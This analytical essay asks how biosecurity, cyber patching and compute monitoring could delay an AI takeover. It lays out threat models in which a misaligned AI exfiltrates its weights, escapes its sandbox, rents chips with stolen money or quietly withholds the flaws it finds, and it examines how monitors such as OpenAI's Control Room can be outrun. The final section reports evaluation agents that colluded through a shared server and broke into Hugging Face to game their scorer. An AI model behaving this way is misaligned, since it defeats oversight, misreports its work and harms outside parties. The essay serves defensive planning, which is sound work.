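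This would matter most against a pathogen like those in AI 2027, which spread without symptoms until the AI triggers them with a chemical spray, so doctors would have nothing to report before then. Buterin argues that widespread sequencing would make it very hard for such a pathogen to infect the world unnoticed, but someone would still have to recognise an unfamiliar sequence as dangerous. Two efforts address this problem, though neither is yet a working national warning system. *ADAPT* proposes a programme for detecting pathogens made with AI, and the start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

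Suppose infections in a city of ten million double every three days. One surveillance system notices when 1 per cent of people are infected, and a better one notices at 0.01 per cent. The better system raises the alarm at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000. The time gained is:

3 × log₂(1 / 0.01) ≈ 20 days

Each extra day of warning takes more sequencing than the last. If the amount of virus in sewage rises in proportion to infections, finding it at an infection level of 0.01 per cent takes about 100 times as much sequencing as finding it at 1 per cent. Each doubling of the sequencing gains only three more days.

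### Protection against any pathogen

Masks, air filters and far-UVC light work even when no one knows which pathogen is in the air. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes and penetrates skin much less than ordinary germicidal ultraviolet. People can stockpile masks and hand them out in an emergency, but they have to install filters and lamps beforehand.

If people in the example pass the disease on after about five days, each of them infects about 3.2 others. Halving transmission would stretch the doubling time from three days to 7.5, and the better surveillance system would then gain about 50 days instead of 20. Cutting transmission to a quarter would make the outbreak shrink. Buterin guesses that better air could achieve this, but the figure is speculative, and office filters don't prevent infections at home.

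Vaccines need this help because they take time to develop. One infection becomes more than eight billion after 33 doublings, so an unchecked outbreak that doubled every three days could, on paper, reach the whole world in 99 days. The first covid vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant partly to speed up vaccine discovery, has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

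Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress (IFP), warn that defenders may not have strong protective equipment ready in time to stop an AI-enabled attack, and that faster AI progress would leave them even less time to prepare. IFP expects developing and deploying vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment to take years, even if AI speeds up the research. Buterin argues that advanced AI could quickly equip buildings with filters and lamps. That may be true of the manufacturing, but his argument is less convincing for the delays that worry IFP, such as approvals in each country and people's reluctance to accept a new product.

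To finish by the end of a one-year window, a three-year programme has to begin at least two years before the window opens. Mask stockpiles are the easiest of these defences to finish in time.

### When response time becomes research time

The 20 days in the outbreak example are response time. They could save a great many lives, because a city can trace and isolate 1,000 people far more easily than 100,000. But they don't delay the first decisive system, and alignment researchers would probably get less done than usual during an epidemic.

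Early detection adds research time if it defeats the attack. Suppose the city needs 30 days to distribute masks and close crowded places. If growth didn't slow, infections would go from 1 per cent to half the population in about 17 days, so the weaker surveillance system would detect the outbreak too late. With the better system, about 10 per cent of people would be infected when the measures began. The epidemic would be terrible, but the city might still have a working government, power stations and police. If the AI system needed all of these to collapse, its plan would fail, and only a more capable system could take over this way.

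Extra warning therefore changes the outcome of the takeover attempt only if the city would otherwise have had too little time to prepare and now has enough. If the city had needed only ten days, it could have acted in time with either surveillance system, and the extra 20 days would have saved lives without changing the outcome of the attempt. If it had needed 60 days, neither system would have given enough warning. Even when better detection defeats the attack, the weakest-route rule limits the research time gained.

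Deterrence can also add research time. Suppose better defences cut the chance of a successful biological attack from 70 to 30 per cent, and a misaligned system will attack only if its odds are better than even. The system then has to wait until it is more capable, and researchers can use the months in between. This works only if the system has no urgent reason to attack at worse odds and knows about the defences, so a secret surveillance network can't deter an attack, even though it might defeat one.

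### Tracing an attack to an AI system

Some biological defences could also reveal that an AI system is misaligned. If a supplier flags a dangerous order, investigators might trace the customer's account and payments to an AI agent, and then to the company that runs it. Developers could study the agent before anyone caught a disease. The new US policy helps by requiring suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by scientists and former officials, calls for mandatory record-keeping, partly so that investigators can trace a threat to its source.

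An investigation could easily end with a person. If a misaligned system persuades a scientist to order the DNA, the supplier has only the scientist's name, and the police may never learn about the AI. Even if they find it, they still have to establish whether it was pursuing its own aims or following a criminal's instructions. That requires records of what the system did and what people had asked it to do, which the supplier doesn't have.

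Wastewater monitoring can show that a virus is spreading, and perhaps that someone engineered it, but seldom who released it. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped the cases and found that they lay in a line downwind of a military plant. An infectious virus would be much harder to trace this way if travellers had carried it between cities. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert panel, warns that the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is responsible for a biological attack, and that AI might design pathogens that evade current attribution methods.

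Masks and air filters provide no information about the attacker. They might stop a pathogen so early that nobody notices the release, and the system that made the pathogen could then try something else.

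## What cyber defence adds to the window

A misaligned system that plans to order DNA needs an account, some money and a computer to run on. If it starts out on its developer's servers, it has to get all of these over networks. The same is true if it plans to black out a city or bribe officials. Because many plans share these early steps, cyber defence matters for more than preventing cyberattacks.

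### What a misaligned system needs from networks

The system's most pressing need is a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, somewhere its developer can't delete them. To get one, it has to break out of the sealed compartment in which it runs, reach the stored weights and send them out unnoticed, even though a large model's weights can fill a terabyte. Flaws in ordinary software can help it break out. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, publishes a list of flaws it has found, including some in Firecracker and runc, two programs that companies use to isolate untrusted code from the rest of a machine. Fixing such flaws protects AI developers along with everyone else, even though a developer's own security doesn't count as societal hardening.

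A stolen copy does nothing until it runs, and running a large model takes many specialised chips. The system could hack into a data centre that has them. Patching the data centre's software makes this harder, and an operator who monitors the machines may notice hundreds of chips running a job that no customer ordered. The system could also rent chips with stolen money. Patches can't prevent that, but checks on cloud customers might.

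Money is probably easier to get than chips. Patches do little against fraud, where the weak point is often a person, but monitoring can help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one of the company's models helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Carlsmith adds that honest AI systems will compete for the easy profits a rogue system might otherwise make, but doubts that safety work should focus on this.

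An AI system that controlled power grids or water supplies could threaten the people who might stop it. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that energy companies still use old control systems that were never meant to connect to the internet, and that operators often can't patch them. This makes monitoring more important. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, describes a model that learns a grid's normal readings and could then flag odd voltages, or code running silently at a substation, before equipment breaks. An intruder that kept its actions within the normal range would be much harder to detect.

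The most ambitious defence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its specification says. A proof rules out unknown flaws as well as known ones. Carlsmith thinks AI could radically improve the world's cybersecurity if it could verify enough code. But a proof doesn't protect against stolen passwords, and very little of today's software has been verified. For now, defenders mostly find flaws one at a time and try to fix them before attackers find them.

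### The adaptation buffer

Defenders have an advantage if they can use the strongest AI models before criminals can. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this head start an adaptation buffer. It is the limited time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

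The buffer is temporary because costs keep falling, which is also the basis of Bernardi and colleagues' case for adaptation. Toner observes that a task needing a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a good laptop a couple of years later. Keeping a capability away from criminals permanently would take increasingly intrusive controls, so Toner would rather delay its spread a little and use the time well.

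Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, since people can start preparing before a dangerous model exists. The preparations need not involve AI, and might include teaching the operators of power grids and hospitals what to expect and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Toner admits that these measures may fail if AI advances very fast, or if those operators prove too hard to change.

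A six-month buffer lengthens the window by D/g rather than by six months, where D is how much the work done in those six months raises T.

### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for public release. In Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 partners who build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the software's flaws first.

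Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts Firefox's total for April at 423 security fixes, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* declares that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

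Mozilla has paid security staff and a browser that updates itself, but volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Fixes there have lagged far behind reports of flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects, and outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, or about 12 per cent.

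On 22 May, the dashboard showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, according to a copy of the figures on the security site Openwall (2026). Maintainers therefore released about 100 fixes a month between May and November. At that pace, they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reported flaws that still had no known fix. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the reports were recent, some are false alarms, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce. But there are too few people to write the fixes, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they could keep up.

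Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its public dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 92 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51 per cent those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records. By either count, few flaws have been fixed compared with the number still awaiting a fix.

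Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines how much of the improvement came from the model itself. It distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

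The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That still saves reviewers a lot of time. However, if older models can find many of the same flaws, attackers can use those models to find them too, so the defenders' head start was shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

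### How long the head start lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it in private and remove its safeguards. The head start ends once such a model is as good at hacking as the restricted one. A summary in *Open-weight models* gives Epoch AI's 16 October estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The estimate is based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A lag of that length starting on 7 April would have ended in October or early November.

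Earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two older open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, so the head start could last longer than the average lag. GLM-5.3's scores are mixed on this point. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test that uses known flaws, but trailed both on a test of writing exploits. Z.ai also held back the model's weights for two weeks while it worked on safety controls, which lengthened the head start slightly.

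### From a released fix to a patched computer

A fix protects people only once they install it. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it. Until people install a fix, it can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Working back from a fix to an exploit used to take experts weeks.

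*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested how much AI shortens the time between a security fix and a working exploit. Given 18 security fixes for Firefox, Mythos Preview turned eight into working exploits, the first in just under an hour. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. The Firefox test used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and real attackers would still have to find targets and avoid detection. But much cheaper models are catching up. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had made one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

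Few organisations can install fixes within hours, and many companies take weeks or months. Windows Autopatch, one of the quicker systems for managing a company's computers, takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Fixes also take time to release, with a median of 19 days for the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied.

Suppose defenders have a six-month head start, every fix is ready on the first day, and people patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. Half of the systems are safe after three months, and 75 per cent after six. The share still open after t months is:

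share still open = (1/2)^(t/3)

| Head start | Fixes ready at once, half patched every 3 months | Fixes ready after 2 months, half patched every 3 months | Fixes ready at once, half patched every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% open | 63% open | 6% open |
| 6 months | 25% open | 40% open | 2% open |
| 7 months | 20% open | 31% open | 1% open |
| 10 months | 10% open | 16% open | 0.1% open |

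If fixes are available immediately, patching twice as fast helps as much as doubling the head start. By comparison, extending a six-month head start by two weeks, with a delay like Z.ai's, raises the share of patched systems from 75 to about 77.5 per cent.

The unpatched quarter can still be enough for an attacker. If a million servers had the flaw, 250,000 are still open, and attackers can find them by scanning the internet. A rogue AI looking for somewhere to hide its weights might need only one. A company with ten affected machines has only about a 6 per cent chance of having patched them all, if each machine independently has a 75 per cent chance of being patched. In practice, more companies are fully protected than this suggests, because careful companies patch nearly everything and careless ones very little. But an attacker can target the careless ones, and can often use passwords saved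 on one machine to reach others.

The systems that stay unpatched tend to include some of the most important. Hospitals and factories have devices that they can update only during planned shutdowns or when the manufacturer allows it. If a tenth of all systems can never be patched, about a third, instead of a quarter, are still unpatched after six months.

Partial patching works better against an attacker that needs many particular targets. A plan to black out a whole country might require disabling hundreds of specific substations, and would fail if most were secure. The chips that run large models are also concentrated in relatively few data centres. Patching the computers there first would do more to deny a rogue system computing power than patching the same number of office computers.

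### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Criminals and spies were making heavy use of AI by the autumn. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers had paired tools meant for testing a network's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI models. Such resale can give attackers access to a model's capabilities before any open-weight model matches them.

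On 5 December the FBI warned that since at least October attackers had been using AI to run several stages of a break-in with little human involvement. The warning followed intrusions into an unclassified CIA system and a database that American police use for warrants and background checks, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Officials suspect hackers linked to China, which rejects the accusation.

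The attacks the NCSC described were fast and cheap but exploited no new weaknesses. Typically, the tools searched for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of easily guessed passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that the weaknesses were not known flaws awaiting a patch. Prompt patching would therefore not have stopped such attacks. But the NCSC stressed that AI has not made established security measures obsolete, and that basic good practice now matters even more.

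That judgement suggests that defences can work but that people may not adopt them. Organisations have had decades to get rid of weak passwords, so a few more months of warning may not change much on their own. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames years of "doing tech on the cheap". The British government has promised £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

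Patching still matters, and may become more important. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon in which 31 per cent of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Attackers who can get in by guessing a password have little reason to buy an exploit. If organisations use stronger passwords, attackers will probably turn more often to exploits, which are getting cheaper.

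### When the frontier model is the attacker

Toner says that the argument for adaptation buffers doesn't cover AI takeover. The buffer works by giving defenders a better model than the attackers have. If the misaligned system is the frontier model, nobody has a better one and the buffer is zero. It could even be negative, because a developer trains and tests a model before anyone else can use it. Epoch AI's review mentions an early internal version of Mythos Preview that came before the one partners received in April. A misaligned model in that position could start looking for flaws before the partners did.

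Demski's worry that misaligned systems would do poor defensive work applies here too. Suppose a misaligned model finds 10,000 flaws and reports 9,900. Human reviewers can confirm that the 9,900 are real, and the project will look like a success, but they have no direct way to tell that the model withheld another 100. They could search the same code with another company's model, but that model could also miss flaws or withhold them.

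Fixed flaws stay fixed, so a later misaligned model has fewer to exploit. How far this raises T depends on how many flaws a stronger model can still find. Encouragingly, Mythos Preview found almost nothing new in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. But in Firefox it found more than ten times as many flaws as Mozilla had found with an earlier Claude model. Some of the increase came from better ways of directing the models, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains. But if each new model finds many new flaws in complicated software, fixing the flaws this year's model finds will do little to slow down next year's model.

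Sudden jumps in capability make this worse. Suppose defenders had raised the threshold for a cyberattack by six months' worth of normal progress in writing exploits. A model that arrived seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did, would cancel the whole gain on the day its training finished.

Defences that don't require anyone to find each flaw should hold up better. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical software in languages such as Rust, which prevent most of the memory errors that many exploits depend on. Formal verification goes further and is especially useful when people don't trust the AI helping them. A small, separate program can check a proof, so a misaligned model could write the proof without being able to fake it. People would still have to make sure the specification covers everything that matters, and a model that helped write it could leave a gap there.

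## What compute monitoring adds to the window

A misaligned system that steals its own weights still needs chips to run them, and an ambitious plan may need a great many. Compute monitoring tracks where chips are, who rents them and what large jobs they run. Biosecurity and cyber defence can only raise the takeover threshold, but compute monitoring might also help governments slow the capability frontier, because they could use the same records to check whether companies were keeping to an agreed limit.

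### Why large AI jobs are visible

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers over and over as it works through its data. California's law on frontier AI covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the news site TensorFeed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a single H100 would need about 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer needs about 29,000 of them:

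10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

The chips exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together. With cooling and other equipment, 29,000 H100s would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite. Very few companies can make such chips, and Carlsmith thinks this narrow supply chain gives significant leverage to efforts to restrain AI.

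Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, thirteen chips, which fit in two ordinary servers, can hold them. If each set of thirteen chips could run 50 copies at once, 100,000 copies would take 26,000 chips. Monitoring might therefore stop a rogue system from running many copies, though one copy could probably still run undetected. How far monitoring raises the takeover threshold depends on whether a takeover needs many copies.

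| Measure | What it records | Who sees the record | What raises an alarm | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration and location checks | Each chip's identity and rough location | The chip maker, and US officials during audits | A chip answers from the wrong place, or not at all | Nvidia has a partial system; a US legal requirement is close to passing |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents the chips and where that company has its headquarters | The cloud provider, and US officials if it needs a licence | A customer from a restricted country wants a lot of computing power | A US rule took effect in November |
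| Reporting of training runs | Which models exceed a compute threshold, and the developer's safety plans | Regulators and, in part, the public | A developer crosses the threshold | California and the EU have laws |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are in the building | The inspectors | Chips are missing, or nobody can account for them | Nvidia checks some customers; no international inspectorate exists |
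| On-chip controls | Whether the chip may run a job | Possibly nobody, since the chip can simply refuse | Someone tries to run a forbidden job | Proposals only |

### Tracking where chips are

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A server at a known location sends a signal, or ping, to a chip, and the chip sends back proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

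maximum distance = speed of light × delay / 2

If a chip in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres from the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can't appear closer than it is.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares pings with alternatives such as video inspections and asking owners to post chips back for checking. It favours pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not to distinguish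 data centres in the same town.

The weak point is how a chip proves its identity, normally with a secret key stored inside it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone who has the chip may be able to extract the key. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then use the key to impersonate a chip in Shanghai. They propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead, and in small tests their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

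*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET, reports that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre after their manufacturer had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the neocloud installs a program that sends readings from its chips to Nvidia. The neocloud can then use the results to show US officials where its chips are.

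Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly enough for three training runs of the size above, and Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement. A smuggler can also leave the program off, and others can notice this only if they know that the chip exists and should be reporting. CSET therefore recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales.

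The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking for advanced chips that leave the United States. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The semiconductor industry's trade group had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account of private talks in which Nvidia's representatives said they could of course do it.

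The Act may turn out weaker than the technology allows. The Commerce Department could accept inspections, or a company's own declaration, instead of pings. The version a House committee passed in March gives the department a year to impose the first requirements (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Exporters would eventually have to report any chip whose checks failed to rule out smuggling, and any signs of tampering. A central record of where each chip is and who uses it would be optional.

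The Act is meant to keep chips out of China, which limits how much it could hinder a misaligned system. If a rogue AI rented chips in Malaysia or Virginia, the chips would stay where they are allowed to be, so location checks would not detect it.

### Checking who rents them

Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence for certain chip shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A data centre may also need a licence if it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. The House has passed a separate bill that would let the department require licences for remote access to chips.

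These rules depend on the customer's nationality. A misaligned system with stolen money could pose as a logistics start-up in Ohio, and checking where the company is headquartered would not expose it. Checks like those banks use against money laundering would be more useful. Providers could ask who owns the company, whether anyone there answers the phone, and why a firm with six employees wants 2,000 chips for a month. A provider can see the size and length of a job without reading the customer's data.

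A system that wants 26,000 chips could also rent 1,000 from each of 26 providers. As with synthetic DNA, a refusal from one supplier achieves little if the customer can go to the next, so providers would have to share their suspicions. Sharing suspicions fails against a system that has hacked a legitimate customer's account, because every check would confirm that the customer is real.

### Reporting large training runs

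California's reporting law instead requires developers above its compute threshold to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, with the heaviest duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and developers must notify the European Commission when they reach it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's compliance with such rules. Officials can use these thresholds to decide which developers to look at, though crossing one doesn't mean that a model is dangerous.

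A fixed threshold misses more each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose training the least capable model that worries officials takes k times the threshold. If the compute needed for that capability falls r-fold a year, developers will be able to train such a model without reporting it after:

years = ln(k) / ln(r)

For example, if the model would take 10²⁷ operations today, k is 10 for California's threshold. The margin lasts 2.1 years if r is 3, and 0.9 years if r is 13. A hundredfold margin would only double these times.

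The first value of r is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Progress may well be faster now. The second value comes from Epoch AI's 2026 estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers the price of running a model on the benchmark, which also falls when chips get cheaper. Because it doesn't measure training efficiency, 13 is better treated as a pessimistic case.

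Regulators could keep the margin constant by dividing the threshold by r every year. At r = 3, California's threshold would fall 81-fold in four years, to about 10²⁴ operations. About 360 H100s could do that much training in 100 days, so regulators would have to oversee far more companies and probably some universities.

Training thresholds also miss what a developer does with a model after training, including using it to design the next one. In November an expert panel advised California to make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan would let the state cap that amount. These proposals are not law, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

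### Inspections and controls inside chips

Inspectors can find chips that no longer answer pings and chips that nobody registered, but the inspectors need to arrive without much warning. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act's inspections need only be "periodic", which would let an operator move smuggled chips out before a scheduled visit. Insiders could tell inspectors where to look, and in May the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

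Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. An inspector enforcing a pause would need to know whether 30,000 chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Power use and network traffic give some clues, since training keeps all the chips busy on one job. To be certain, the inspector might need access to the company's software and data, which rivals and foreign governments would want to see.

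Different chips could make monitoring easier. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years on training new frontier models. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models well but are impractical for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the concentrated supply chain makes this feasible (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). The millions of training chips already in data centres would still need monitoring.

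Inference-only chips would slow the development of frontier models, but a rogue copy of an existing model could still run on them. Holliday mentions a stricter version that runs only approved models. This could keep a rogue system off the hardware, provided that the system couldn't forge an approval and didn't already have one.

American law isn't heading toward requiring kill switches in chips. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the Act can't be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The organisation describes this as a ban, but the quoted clause only rules out a requirement. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that data centres need kill switches in the hardware itself, because safety software assumes that the hardware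 will obey. But anyone who stole the codes for these switches could turn off everyone else's chips, including those that defenders rely on.

### Raising the threshold and slowing the frontier

Compute monitoring can affect two terms in the formula for the window: the takeover threshold and the growth rate g. Suppose the takeover threshold is 14 points above the usefulness threshold and the frontier advances 14 points a year, so that the window lasts 12 months. If denying hardware to rogue systems raised the takeover threshold by 7 points, the window would last 18 months. If monitoring instead allowed governments to enforce an agreement that halved g, the window would last 24 months. With both changes, it would last 36 months.

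The second effect may be larger, but it depends on governments choosing to slow down, which monitoring alone can't bring about. Monitoring can let each government check that the others have kept their word, and few would risk slowing down without that check.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is built around this second use. It calls for an "Off Switch": the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere if governments decide to. MIRI wants to follow this with a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades, but argues that even people who see no need for a Halt should want the ability to impose one. MIRI doubts that investment in defensive technology can keep up with attackers, since biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against.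 It therefore has little faith in most hardening, though compute monitoring is near the centre of its plan.

The agenda leaves many practical questions open, including which chips governments would need to watch after a Halt begins. The answer could change over time. If researchers kept improving training methods during a Halt, ever smaller groups of chips would become dangerous, and inspectors would have to track more of them every year. If the Halt also stopped that research, r in the decay formula would fall towards 1 and a given margin would last much longer. But a ban on research would be harder to enforce, because officials can find a 40-megawatt building far more easily than a person working on a new training method.

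### A misaligned system on its developer's own chips

All these measures are weakest against a misaligned system that stays inside a large AI company. Such a system runs on registered chips, in the right building, as part of a reported training run. It will still pass every outside check if it sabotages safety research or plants hidden flaws in its successor. By the weakest-route rule, keeping chips from escaped systems does not raise the threshold if a system can take over without escaping.

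Developers can monitor these chips themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. It can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model keeps checking that the number is still valid. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system cancels its number. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent approvals instead of checking every request, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

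Governments could require this kind of internal security. California's panel wants developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

Cancelling a job within 35 seconds could interrupt a theft of model weights early. Copying a terabyte of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes more than 13 minutes, so a thief would have about 4 per cent of them after 35 seconds. But deciding to intervene may take longer, and in half an hour the thief could copy the weights twice. Cancelling a job also stops only the model's output, so a copying program that the model had already started might carry on until something else stopped it.

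OpenAI also looks for models running outside Control Room, and says that in September its monitor caught a research model that had contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A monitor could recognise that contact, but it would have much less evidence if a model quietly wrote slightly worse safety code. The 35 seconds Control Room takes to stop a model begin only after a person or a system decides that the job should stop.

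## Whether misaligned systems are caught while they can still be stopped

The third link in the argument is that people catch and study misaligned systems within the window. In 2026, AI systems from several leading developers broke into outside computers or misused real websites, mostly while their developers were testing them. None of these systems was close to being able to take over, so the incidents are a fairly easy test of detection. A system that could take over would presumably be harder to catch.

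### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, ran without internet access and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

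Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages on a shared server meant for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. They fit the definition of a misaligned system because they pursued a passing score when OpenAI wanted an honest measurement.

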